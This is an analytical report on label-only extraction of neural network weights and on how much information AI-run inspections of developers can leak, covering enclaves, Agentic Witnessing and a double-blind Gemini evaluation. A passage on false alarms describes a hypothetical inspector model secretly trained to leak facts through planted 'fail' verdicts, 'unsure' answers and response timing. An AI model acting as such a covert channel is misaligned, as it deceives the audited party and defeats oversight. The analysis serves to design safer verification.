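Ito and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first complete extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone. They trained four networks, two on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST, each with 784 inputs, ten classes, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. To extract them, they had to solve three problems with grouping and develop a better way to find signs.

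Sometimes a neuron in one layer is off wherever a neuron in the next layer switches, so the bends in the boundary don't reveal the weight between them. Where possible, the researchers moved along the boundary to a region where the earlier neuron was on. Otherwise they recovered the weight through the following layer, as with persistent neurons.

Bends from a neuron in a later layer can also pass the grouping test and produce a neuron that doesn't exist. To catch these false neurons, the attack predicted where else the candidate neuron's switching surface should cross the boundary and checked whether the boundary bent there. The third problem was that several bends could lie on one flat piece of the boundary, whose normal then looked like a weight vector. The attack rejected such groups by comparing the candidate with the normals already measured.

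Finally, they checked all the signs together. If the signs are right, each normal must be a combination of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on at that point. They counted violations of this rule and kept flipping whichever sign reduced the count most.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Parameters | Neurons recovered | Labels used | Labels per parameter | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
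| MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 74 of 74 | 2^32.31 (5.3 billion) | 393,000 | 98.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 74 of 74 | 2^32.30 (5.3 billion) | 390,000 | 100.00% |
| MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 103 of 106 | 2^36.62 (106 billion) | 7.5 million | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 105 of 106 | 2^36.62 (106 billion) | 7.5 million | 99.74% |

The neuron counts include the ten output units. The four missing neurons were either off for every input or on for at most 1% of random inputs. Every recovered hidden-layer weight vector was within 0.00001 of the true one after scaling to length 1. Once the bends were found, the remaining computation took between two minutes and about two hours per network.

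Ito's team measured the agreement in the last column on 100,000 inputs of random noise, not on pictures. A neuron that is on for 1% of noise inputs might be on for most pictures of a 7, so the six-layer copies could agree less often on real digits. The four-layer MNIST copy had the lowest score even though it had no missing neurons, so its 1.5% of wrong labels probably came from numerical errors.

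### The price of one parameter

The four-layer network has 13,546 parameters, so 5.3 billion labels amount to roughly 390,000 per parameter. The first layer has 784 × 16 weights and 16 biases, or 12,560 parameters. Each of the next three layers has 16 × 16 weights and 16 biases, or 272 parameters, for a total of 816. The output layer has 16 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 170 parameters.

The researchers used nearly all the labels to collect bends. They collected 20,000 bends for each four-layer network, using about 265,000 labels per bend, because every bend has two normals and measuring each normal takes a binary search for each of the 784 inputs. For the six-layer networks they collected 400,000 bends, 20 times as many, although the two extra layers added only 544 parameters. The ratio of labels to parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many labels an attack on any other network would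 need, since that number evidently rises steeply with depth.

The labels needed to recover the weights of a four-layer network would cost about $530,000 at Amazon's 2016 price for predictions, and those for a six-layer network would cost over $10 million. A service that answered 1,000 queries a second would take two months to supply the labels for the four-layer network and more than three years for the six-layer one. By comparison, someone who has the MNIST images can train a similar network on a laptop in minutes.

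As with linear models, extraction takes far fewer queries when the attacker can see raw scores. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used them to extract a network with about 100,000 parameters from 2^21.5 queries, or about 30 per parameter. Their network had only one hidden layer, so the comparison overstates how much hiding the scores helps, but the difference is still very large.

In principle, an attack could use far fewer than 390,000 labels per parameter. At 64 bits each, 13,546 parameters hold about 867,000 bits. A label from ten classes carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, so about 261,000 labels could carry all of those bits. The attack used about 20,000 times as many. Nobody has shown how close to that minimum an attacker could get, but there seems to be much room for improvement, and Ito and colleagues name collecting bends more efficiently as the next problem to solve.

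### Faster grouping and convolutional networks

Carlini's team left out the running time for grouping the bends. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) sped up this step with two tests in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. The faster test computes a rough estimate of the neuron's weight vector from each bend separately. If two bends belong to the same neuron, their estimates point in nearly the same or opposite directions, which one vector multiplication can check. This test took about a minute to group 2,000 bends, compared with 847 hours for the original test.

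Their attack recovered weights up to sign, from labels alone, in a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first layer took about three minutes and the second about four hours. They estimate that the original test would have needed two months for the second layer. They stopped after 26 of the 64 neurons in the third layer. On a network with the same shape as Carlini's CIFAR-10 network, they still used the network's internals to find the bends, but not to group them. From 100,000 bends they recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second. They estimate that the original grouping test would have taken 94 years for the first layer alone. Carlini's team had expected weeks, but the two estimates assume different implementations and machines.

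The same paper extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture, so many neurons share the same weights. The attacker can therefore pool bends from different neurons. Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered both convolutional layers in 12.65 hours from about 2.1 billion (2^30.96) labels. These layers hold 2,550 kernel weights, so the attack used about 820,000 labels per weight. It did not cover the fully connected layers that follow.

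### Agreement without the weights

Recovering only some of the weights might still be useful if the attacker can train the rest. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) extract as many weight vectors as they can, hold those fixed, and train the remaining parameters to reproduce the victim model's labels, a method known as distillation.

For the two smallest networks in the study, which were built for it, the copies gave the same label as the original on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 new inputs. For two CIFAR-10 networks, agreement was only 56% and 58%. This was better than distillation alone, but low for an attack whose extraction stage had access to the original network's gradients, hidden activations and even its true weights.

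These scores contrast sharply with Carlini and colleagues' success on a CIFAR-10 network. They tested each layer on the assumption that the earlier ones had been recovered perfectly, whereas Biswas and colleagues had to assemble a whole network, where errors in one layer affect the next. The networks and methods also differ, so the comparison is loose, but a high recovery rate for separate layers doesn't guarantee a good copy of the whole network.

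High agreement doesn't guarantee that the weights were recovered either. When Biswas and colleagues stopped the sign search from reading the victim's weights, it got more signs wrong, yet the finished copies still agreed closely with the original. Even a perfect set of labels can't fully determine the weights, because reordering the neurons in a layer or adding the same amount to every class score changes no label. The 98% agreement that Ito's team reached would be weak evidence of extraction by itself, but it is convincing because they also compared the weight vectors directly.

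Biswas's team also tried networks with Leaky ReLU neurons, which pass on a small fraction of a negative result instead of zero. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. Leaky ReLU did not make recovery easier in every layer and design, but the results suggest that the type of neuron can considerably affect how exposed a network is.

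### Why the attacks don't reach a frontier language model

All the complete attacks depend on conditions that a small research network can meet and a frontier language model mostly can't.

The first is that the attacker can submit any real numbers as inputs. Measuring a normal takes binary searches with very small changes to the input. A language model accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the search has no inputs to try between "cat" and "dog". Models that also accept pictures come closer to meeting this condition, but an ordinary picture file allows only 256 levels of each colour, which is far too coarse to locate a bend to many decimal places.

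The attacks also need precise arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues used 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Companies usually run large models with 16 bits or fewer, which leaves about three digits. Rounding this coarse would make the exact position of a bend hard to find and could create false bends. Many services also choose words partly at random, which causes errors in a binary search.

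The attacker must know the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. Frontier developers often keep these details secret, but that secrecy may be the weakest protection, since the details can leak and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) is an attempt to extract networks without them.

The type of network is a more basic obstacle. Most of the attacks require fully connected ReLU layers, and the work on LeNet-5 relaxes this only to allow convolutions. Language models use attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so the pieces between switches are no longer flat. Many also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Smooth neurons have no switching point, so the boundary curves gradually, with no sharp bend to find.

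Even if an attacker got around all of this, extracting a model with 100 billion parameters at 390,000 labels per parameter would take about 4 × 10^16 labels, or more than 1,200 years at a million labels a second. That estimate is optimistic, because the number of labels needed per parameter rose nineteenfold when Ito's team added two layers of 16 neurons.

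## Is an inspector's verdict the same kind of answer as a class label?

Like a hard label, an inspector's verdict is a single choice from a short fixed list, but it can be about a much wider range of secrets. A counterparty such as B would get far fewer answers than an attacker querying a public classifier, but each could be much more valuable because the inspector has read A's files.

### Labels and verdicts compared

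| | Label from a public classifier | Verdict from an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The attacker, with almost no limits | The counterparty alone or both sides together, depending on the design |
| What the answer depends on | The model's parameters, which keep only faint traces of most training records | Anything the inspector can read, including data, logs, code and weights |
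| How exact it is | Exactly what the model returns, but usually weak evidence about the secret | Usually a direct answer about the secret, though the inspector can make mistakes |
| How many answers the asker gets | Thousands to billions | Perhaps 40 |
| Whether the owner can refuse | Seldom, and hardly ever for a single query | Yes for the whole inspection, and in some designs for each question |

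In Rowstron's system, B would use an AI agent that plans each question after seeing the previous answer. A would set the number of questions and the number of times the inspector may consult A's files for each one (50, for example). A could refuse the audit altogether, but once the session started, B's questions would go straight to the inspector and A couldn't veto any of them. A would see which files the inspector opens and countersign each answer, but would get the wording of the questions only at the end, in an encrypted log.

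Refusing a single question can reveal the answer. Suppose A approves the question "is this company's archive in your data?" only when the true answer is "no". B then learns as much from a refusal as from a "yes". To avoid this, A has to decide which kinds of question to accept without considering the true answers.

Verdicts can also be wrong. In Rowstron's system, the inspector reads A's files through tools that A runs, including the search function. A must commit to a cryptographic fingerprint of every file before the session, which stops A from changing a file during it, but the inspector has no way to find a file that A left out at the start. The inspector is also more likely to make mistakes on questions that need judgement, such as whether a codebase implements a published paper's method, than on whether a particular file exists.

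Some verdicts carry more information than a yes or a no. Rowstron's inspector can also answer "unsure" or "error", and an "unsure" about whether a document is in the data could mean that the inspector found something similar. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a system whose verdicts can include scores, for example on a test of how well a model resists malicious instructions hidden in its input. Such a score is closer to a confidence vector than to a hard label.

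### Is this document in the training set?

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives several reasons why companies keep their training data secret, including that it is expensive to assemble, that it may contain personal information, and that secrecy protects them against copyright claims. It also notes that an evaluator who could ask whether a dataset contains a given item might use the answers to identify copyright violations. A single "yes" could therefore do A a lot of damage.

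Because the inspector can look in the files, B can ask about many documents at once, which a label-only attacker can't do.

Suppose B has a numbered list of a million documents and knows that A trained on at least one of them. B asks the inspector whether any of documents 1 to 500,000 is in A's training data. If the answer is "yes", B next asks about documents 1 to 250,000, and if it is "no", about 500,001 to 750,000. Each answer halves the remaining list, and 2^20 is 1,048,576, so 20 answers are enough to reduce it to one document that A trained on. If A trained on several, the search ends at one of them, and finding another takes up to 20 more questions, so B could identify two documents with a budget of 40.

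B can do damage without naming individual documents. In the earlier example, B used labels to test 40 items from an archive and could expect two or three flags if A had used it. The inspector could settle whether A used the archive by answering one question about all of it, which would leave B 39 questions for other archives. If B asks "is any of these million documents in the data?" and the inspector answers "no", B learns that none of them is.

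Rowstron limits the amount of text in a session as well as the number of questions, so B couldn't paste in half a million documents. But a short description, such as "anything this newspaper published before June 2014", can define a very large group. Wrong answers are a more serious problem, as in any binary search. If the inspector were wrong 5% of the time, with independent errors, all 20 answers would be right only 36% of the time. B could at least check the result with one more question about the final document.

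A can't easily stop this by banning questions about groups, because the agreement needs one. "Do the data contain anything from the agreed list of weapons documents?" has the same form as B's first question about the newspaper. If the answer is "yes", B also has a good reason to find out which document it is, and the natural way is to keep halving the list. The two questions differ in who wrote the list and whether B may ask again about part of it.

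### How much computation did the training run use?

B can search for a secret number with the same binary search that located a classifier's threshold. Suppose the agreement set the limit at 10^28 operations instead of 10^26, and A's run used 3 × 10^26. B can guess from the quality of A's chatbot that the run took at least 10^26 operations. To check compliance, B only needs to know whether the run exceeded 10^28, but B also asks about other thresholds.

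| Question: did the run use more than… | Verdict | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10^26? | no | 1 to 10 × 10^26 |
| 3.16 × 10^26? | no | 1 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
| 1.78 × 10^26? | yes | 1.78 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
| 2.37 × 10^26? | yes | 2.37 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
| 2.74 × 10^26? | yes | 2.74 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
| 2.94 × 10^26? | yes | 2.94 to 3.16 × 10^26 |

After six verdicts, the top of the range is only 7.5% above the bottom. B set each threshold at the geometric mean of the range's two ends. The first was 10^27, which is ten times 10^26 and a tenth of 10^28. Ordinary midpoints would have left a much less precise range, from about 2.5 to 4.1 × 10^26.

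Forty verdicts would be enough to do this for six different numbers, provided B already knew each to within a factor of 100. The number of parameters would be an obvious choice. Bucknall and colleagues write that companies now leave architectural details out of their technical reports for competitive reasons, and may also withhold token probabilities because outsiders could infer the architecture from them. An inspector who answered threshold questions about the architecture would directly reveal what a company would be protecting by withholding those probabilities.

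The last few verdicts in such a search may be less useful than their precision suggests. A's total depends on whether it includes failed runs, fine-tuning, and the computation used to generate training examples. If these add 20%, knowing the total to within 7.5% is of little use unless B also knows which of them the inspector counted. For many purposes, though, a rough figure would be enough for B, and three verdicts give one to within a factor of 1.8.

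### Does the model pass this test?

Questions about behaviour are different because the answer comes from A's model, not from the inspector's reading of the files. The inspector gives the model an input *x*, grades the response, and returns "pass" or "fail". The model and the grading rule together form a two-class classifier, and the verdict is its hard label for *x*. The extraction attacks therefore apply unchanged and need just as many queries. Copying a network with 13,546 parameters took 5.3 billion labels, so 40 verdicts would reveal practically nothing about the weights of a large language model.

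If A sells access to the model, B can get the same kind of answer that way without using any of the 40 questions. B gains more from verdicts on versions the public can't use. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators often need a version without safeguards, because a model's refusals of dangerous requests hide what it can do. B might learn from a single "pass" that A's model can plan a certain kind of cyberattack, which B would never have learned from A's public chatbot.

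B can learn more if it also controls the details of the test. Suppose the agreed test has 1,000 questions and A's model must score below a set mark. If B may change the mark and ask again, ten verdicts are enough to find the exact score, since there are 1,001 possible scores. If B may also change the questions, it can submit a single-question test and get the model's label for that input.

Evaluators increasingly want to see inside the model as well. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that testing a model only from the outside can't reliably detect some problems, such as suppressed capabilities. It proposes giving evaluators signals from the model's internal computations, but not the parameters, and limiting what leaves the secure environment. These signals could contain far more information about the weights than a pass-or-fail verdict, so the proposal has to limit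 the risk of extraction.

### One standard agreed in advance

B's searches for a document, a compute figure and a test score all depend on choosing each question after seeing the last answer. The two governments can rule out these searches by agreeing beforehand on the list of weapons documents, the compute limit, and the test with its pass mark. The inspector would then return one verdict on whether A had met all three conditions. B would learn whether A complied and, if the verdict were "pass", very little else. Asking the same question about the same model again would tell B nothing new, unless the inspector sometimes made mistakes.

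The disadvantage is that A can prepare for the inspection. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers who know an evaluator's metrics have an incentive to build models just to meet them. A could remove the listed documents but keep paraphrases of them, or train its model to do badly on the agreed questions. Bucknall's team therefore treats the evaluator's test questions and methods as secrets to protect, along with the developer's weights. B also can't follow up a suspicion that the standard doesn't cover.

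A would like to see every question before the inspection, and B has good reasons not to show them. A proposal from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, includes both approaches, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). To check versions of a model saved during training, the developer could run a fixed set of tests itself, or an outside evaluator could probe the model and adapt its questions to the answers. The fixed set would leak less, but it would make it harder for the evaluator to investigate anything unexpected.

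A law can also require more than a verdict. According to MINT Research, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries of them. Even if the standard is fixed, a summary is free text, so its length and wording could reveal things that a "pass" would not.

### Auditor in a box

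*Auditor in a box*, a 2026 blog post, proposes an inspection system in which both sides approve everything before it runs. An open AI model works in a secure enclave, which is part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it's running, which both sides can check.

1. The two sides write a plan that lists the inputs, the steps (ordinary code or prompts for the AI model) and the outputs. Both sign it.
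2. Each side encrypts its private data so that only the enclave can read them, and sends them in.
3. The enclave carries out the signed plan and nothing else.
4. A filter made of ordinary code releases the agreed output, which the plan can restrict to a single bit.

The filter matters because it releases only one bit whatever the AI model does, even if someone tricks the model into writing out A's source code. A related paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, adds that the enclave never runs a question outside the agreed scope, and that changing the scope takes new signatures from both sides. B could therefore run the six-step search on A's compute only if A signed each threshold, or carelessly signed a plan that let B fill in the threshold later.

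The limit of one bit applies to each run, and some checks in the post would run repeatedly, for example to release one bit a week. To choose the checks, an auditor would first spend time inside the company, with access to its data and part of its code. The auditor would turn the most useful questions into automatic checks, then come back periodically to make sure the company hadn't disconnected them. This should produce better questions than B could write from outside, but the auditor would also have far more side information than B to help interpret each bit.

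The inspector can still answer only from the information it has. The post gives the example of working out how a company's scheduling software allocates its chips, which might require context that the enclave doesn't contain. A verdict on total compute could therefore be wrong even if the AI model reasoned perfectly.

In the worked example, the enclave releases more than one bit. A user uploads a batch of her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of the conversations were about work. The enclave releases the counts of work and personal conversations, subject to a minimum group size of three. With 1,000 conversations there are about 1,000 possible answers, or roughly ten bits. This seems harmless for chat messages, but would be less so if the counts described A's training data.

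The appeals process can leak information too. If the inspector wrongly flags A, the post lets A make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that caused the flag, and run the check again. A can also propose a second question whose answer shows that the flag was a mistake. In the post's example, a flagged mention of a public figure turns out to be the name of an internal product. The second question clears the company, but the other side also learns about the product name.

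The post suggests a public record of every appeal to discourage people from filing repeated appeals until one succeeds. When an appeal succeeds, the AI model in the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Four words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry up to about 40 bits, as much as 40 yes-or-no verdicts. Most summaries would carry much less, but strictly limiting the verdict doesn't help if the model can also publish free text about the private data. The post also argues that an easy appeals process lets the inspector be more sensitive, since mistakes are easy to correct. That may well be right for accuracy, but more false alarms would mean more appeals and more leakage.

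The prototype runs example plans in a real enclave, but it isn't secure yet. Anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and no hostile counterparty has tried to break it.

### What left the enclave in the Gemini evaluation

The double-blind evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 put more weight on keeping the questions secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has seen its test questions to a student who has peeked at an exam, whose perfect score means nothing. An evaluator who sends prompts through a company's ordinary service reveals them to the company. To avoid this, the partners put the model and the prompts in an enclave, so that neither side could see the other's secrets.

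*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two evaluations. In one, AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI companies, used prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

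The general design described by Trask and colleagues sends only aggregate metrics to the evaluator. In AVERI's run, however, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted them and the model's outputs, and had its own staff grade the outputs. The model's full responses therefore went from the enclave to AVERI in encrypted form. AVERI then wrote a confidential report for Google, according to MINT Research.

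| Who | What they received from AVERI's run | What they did not see |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI | Gemini's full responses to the prompts | The model's weights and some of Google's code |
| Google | A confidential report from AVERI, with comments and a few figures | The prompts and the responses |
| The public | A description of the method | Any safety score for the model |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could not see the prompts or responses in either evaluation. OpenMined is a non-profit that makes the software used to manage the submissions and approvals.

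AVERI received the full text of the responses instead of verdicts, and that text holds far more information than 40 yes-or-no answers. This probably did Google little harm, because Google already offered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to customers, and a customer with the same prompts could have collected similar responses. The risk would be much greater with an unreleased model whose safeguards had been removed, because its responses could contain dangerous instructions as well as information about what the model can do.

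The method could also produce a verdict. The parties choose who gets the result, and the evaluator can submit its own grading code, so the enclave could grade the responses and release only "pass" or "fail". But Google couldn't have examined the prompts beforehand, since the purpose was to hide them. It could refuse the whole evaluation but couldn't object to a particular prompt. Developer A would likewise have to accept behaviour questions without knowing what they were.

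AVERI also had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Google had planned to hide parts of its code only where they used functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. Rewriting the model's software entirely with open-source components proved too much work, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't check all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint. An institute working with a cooperative company may find these terms acceptable, but a rival state probably wouldn't.

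### False alarms as signals

These designs protect A from a curious counterparty, but they assume that the inspector answers honestly. Suppose the inspector is a closed AI model that B trusts and A has never been able to examine. B could have secretly trained it to wrongly answer "fail" on question 17 if A uses a certain new training technique, and to tell the truth otherwise. A would appeal and win, but B would already know about the technique. A could read every question in the log and find nothing wrong, because B never openly asked about the technique.

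The usual reply is that this can pass only a few bits, which is true if false alarms are rare. If A should pass 40 questions, a single false alarm can fall on any of the 40 or be absent, so there are 41 possibilities and at most 5.4 bits. Allowing two false alarms raises the limit to 9.7 bits. Many more would ruin the inspection for B and give A many successful appeals to cite in a complaint.

A few bits are far too little to carry a model's weights or a document, so the reply is convincing for those secrets but weaker for single facts. Five bits can answer five yes-or-no questions, such as whether A has a certain technique or plans to release a model this year. The dishonest inspector can also choose which facts to send after reading everything, whereas B has to write its questions without seeing the files. An open model that both sides can examine should make a hidden rule harder to plant,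 though researchers can't yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule one out. Another option is to use five models from different makers and release only the majority's answer, so that three makers would have to collude to control it.

A dishonest inspector can also send signals that are harder to notice than a false alarm. It could answer "unsure" to a question it could easily have settled, which A might mistake for honest hesitation. It could also vary its response time. If B can tell answers apart to the nearest minute within a 20-minute limit, the timing alone carries up to 4.3 bits per answer, or about 173 bits over 40 questions. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes, but didn't build this into the prototype.

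## How much can a limited number of verdicts reveal?

A counterparty that asks an inspector 40 questions, and gets one of four answers each time, can learn at most 80 bits on average, however it chooses the questions. This limit comes from counting the possible answers, so it also applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet. It protects a model's weights very well but does little to protect the main facts about a training method. The limit covers only the answers, and the counterparty can also learn from other signals, such as how long each answer took.

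### The counting limit

If B asks three yes-or-no questions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible transcripts, or complete series of answers. There are still only eight if B waits for each answer before writing the next question. With *k* questions and *m* possible answers to each, there are at most *m*^*k* transcripts.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if B thought both answers equally likely. A session with *N* possible transcripts carries at most log₂(*N*) bits, so *k* questions with *m* possible answers each carry at most *k* × log₂(*m*) bits. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves this in two steps. First, the answers can't reveal more bits about the secret than the uncertainty about the answers themselves. Second, the uncertainty among *N* outcomes is at most log₂(*N*) bits, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely.

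Choosing questions adaptively often helps B get closer to the limit, but it never raises the limit, and sometimes B doesn't need it. In the search of a million documents, if A had trained on exactly one of them, B could write all 20 questions in advance by numbering the documents in binary and asking for each digit of that document's number. Choosing questions at random doesn't raise the limit either. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) proves that, for systems that always respond the same way to the same inputs, it is enough to count the outputs B could see under its best non-random strategy to find the limit.

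The average number of bits leaked can understate a serious leak. Mestel recounts an example from Smith in which a system reveals the whole secret one time in eight and nothing otherwise. If the secret is a 256-bit key, the average leak is only 32 bits, even though B sometimes gets the entire key. B's chance of guessing the secret is therefore a better measure.

The counting argument also limits this chance. Suppose B's best guess before the session is right with probability *p*, so no value of the secret has a probability above *p*. After the session, B has one best guess for each transcript. The probability that a particular transcript occurs and B's guess for it is right is at most *p*, because the guess is a single value. Summing over all the transcripts, B's chance of guessing right is at most *m*^*k* × *p*. *Fuzzy Extractors* proves this result, which holds even if the inspector makes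 mistakes or secretly works for B.

B can still be lucky. If B asks whether the key is one particular string and the answer is "yes", that one answer reveals all 256 bits, but the chance of this is 2^−256. More generally, *Fuzzy Extractors* shows that there is at most a one-in-a-million probability that B's chance of guessing the key after a session is more than a million times the average.

Mestel describes two extensions that matter for inspections. The same factor limits any reward B could earn from its guess, including partial credit for a near miss. It also limits what B can learn about a secret that isn't in A's files but is related to them, such as the date of A's next release.

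### Agentic Witnessing

The budget of 40 questions comes from Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing, in which AI agents act as the Verifier (the counterparty), the Prover (the developer) and the Auditor (the inspector). The Prover opens a session by signing a ticket that states the limits on questions and file requests, then starts the Auditor. The Auditor's code is public, so both sides can check what the enclave is running. The Verifier breaks a broad request, such as whether a codebase implements a published method, into short questions. A filter made of ordinary code lets out only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and the Verifier gets a signed certificate for each answer.

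An answer chosen from four options carries at most log₂(4) = 2 bits, so the answers to 40 questions carry at most 80 bits. Rowstron explains the need for a limit with the example of a Verifier who asks whether each bit of a secret key in turn is 1, and so learns the whole key in as many questions as it has bits.

Rowstron tested the system on the code of 21 computer science papers, using Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the Auditor's model. The code was public, but Rowstron treated it as private. The Verifier had to find out whether the code implemented the paper, and the answer was "yes" for 18 of the 21. The other three verdicts look right. For example, the repository for a system called StreamBox contained the system's name but not its memory management or other main components. The Verifier also had to find out whether the paper's results came from the code, and the answer was "yes" for 19.

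As a control, Rowstron gave the Verifier a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase. All 42 answers to these two questions were then "no". Three other questions, about testing, code quality and cryptography, did not depend on the paper, but 18 of their 63 answers changed between the two runs, so verdicts on matters of judgement were fairly noisy.

Rowstron also gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the files. It agreed with every answer to the first two questions and disagreed with 11 of the other 63. This is a weak check, because the tool ran on the same model and had access to the verdicts it was checking.

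When Rowstron ran the system on its own code and a draft of the paper, it reported that the code lacked the limits on questions described in the draft. He had not yet added them.

The experiment tested accuracy much more than leakage. Nobody seriously tried to extract secrets, and the enclave was an emulation. Everything the Auditor read also went to Google's remote model, and the 80-bit limit doesn't cover that data because it applies only to what the Verifier receives. Rowstron notes that a smaller model could run inside the enclave, though it would reason less well.

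The 21 audits took between 23 and 54 questions each. A budget of 40 questions per audit would have cut seven of them short. Raising it to 54 would raise the limit on leakage to 108 bits.

### What fits into 80 bits

A session that reveals at most 80 bits can raise B's chance of guessing a random 256-bit key from 2^−256 to at most 2^−176, or about one in 10^53. A model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits, and 80 bits are enough for five parameters.

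Forty yes-or-no questions can reveal a short secret. A random password of eight lower-case letters has 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible values. This is less than 2^38, so B could find it with 38 questions. B could instead use the session to settle 40 facts about A's training method, such as whether A generates training examples with an older model, uses a particular optimiser, or has abandoned a technique that it published last year. In principle B could settle 80 facts by getting the Auditor to use its four possible answers as a code for two facts at a time, though an honest Auditor should refuse.

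The limit is tight for direct questions, because B can reach it, but very loose for the known attacks on classifiers. Ito and colleagues needed 5.3 billion labels to extract their smallest networks. At 40 answers a session, this would take about 130 million sessions, or 5,000 years if each lasted 20 minutes. The counting limit would allow the same extraction in about 6,500 sessions, since a label from ten classes can carry up to 3.3 bits.

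In membership inference, a label also reveals much less than a direct answer would. Even in the one-query attack that found 7% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, a label gives only about 0.03 bits about whether a record is a member, assuming even odds beforehand. B would get a full bit by asking the inspector directly.

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives an example from the theory of information leakage of how loose such limits can be. Ten combined uses of a leaky system reveal 0.13 bits about the secret, while a limit calculated from the system's capacity allows 4.1 bits. The limit has to hold for every secret and every way of guessing it, so it can be far above the leak in a particular case.

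### Expected and unexpected verdicts

Most verdicts carry less than one bit, because B can usually predict them. A verdict that B expected with probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits. If B was 95% sure that A would pass, a "pass" carries 0.07 bits and a "fail" carries 4.3 bits. The average is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.3, or about 0.29 bits.

| B's estimate that A will pass | Bits in a "pass" | Bits in a "fail" | Average |
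|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

A single "fail" can carry more than one bit because the one-bit limit applies to the average. Forty passes, each expected with 95% probability and independent of the others, together carry only about 3 bits.

*Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that checking one guess against a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10^−18 bits, because the guess is almost certain to be wrong. The check would leak a full bit if both answers were equally likely.

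These averages are reassuring for the questions an agreement needs, since most developers who submit to an inspection will presumably expect to pass. They are less reassuring for questions that B writes. In the search for A's compute figure, B got close to one bit from each answer by putting each threshold in the middle of the remaining range, which made both answers about equally likely.

An honest "fail" leaks information under any design, because the purpose of the inspection is to find failures. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) looks for ways to check an AI system's output without seeing the confidential data behind it, such as the medical records used to assess whether an employee is fit for work. It requires that the checker learn nothing "beyond what the claim itself reveals". If nearly every employee is fit, an employer who is told that one of them isn't still learns a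 lot about that person's health, however good the cryptography is.

### More sessions and more counterparties

The 80-bit limit applies to one session, so if B inspects A every month, twelve sessions allow 960 bits. Rowstron's argument that the budget makes it infeasible to reconstruct a 256-bit key holds only if there are few sessions. B's chance of guessing the key is at most 2^−176 after one session, 2^−96 after two, and 2^−16, or one in 65,536, after three. After four sessions, the limit no longer rules out B learning the whole key. With plain yes-or-no answers, B would need seven sessions to get the key one bit at a time.

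The Auditor keeps no memory between sessions, so A would have to keep a running total itself, which it can do because it issues the tickets. A can also change a secret key between sessions, which makes the bits B has collected useless, but it can't easily change a training method.

Several counterparties can pool their answers. If B and two allies each have a session, they can learn up to 240 bits in total. They can agree beforehand to ask for different things, such as different digits of a document's number. They may not have to trust each other, since each answer comes with a signed certificate that B could show its allies as proof. A single counterparty could also pose as several. Anthropic accused the three Chinese laboratories of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Posing as several counterparties would be very hard for a state, but easier for a company that inspects possible business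 partners.

Pooling answers doesn't help counterparties much if they all have to ask the same agreed questions about the same model. A second copy of a correct answer adds nothing, so the group would learn something new only from differences between noisy answers.

### Response times

The count of four possible answers assumes that B can't tell one "false" from another, but B also sees how long each answer took. When Rowstron put six simple questions to his own code, the answers took between 16 and 126 seconds. The fastest took two file requests and the slowest took 13, so the time depended partly on how much the Auditor had to read. If B asks about a document and gets "false" after an unusually long wait, the Auditor may have found something similar and read it closely.

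Timing can therefore leak information even if the Auditor is honest. If B can measure the time to the nearest ten seconds within a two-minute limit, each question has 48 possible outcomes instead of four. This allows up to 223 bits per session, nearly three times Rowstron's limit.

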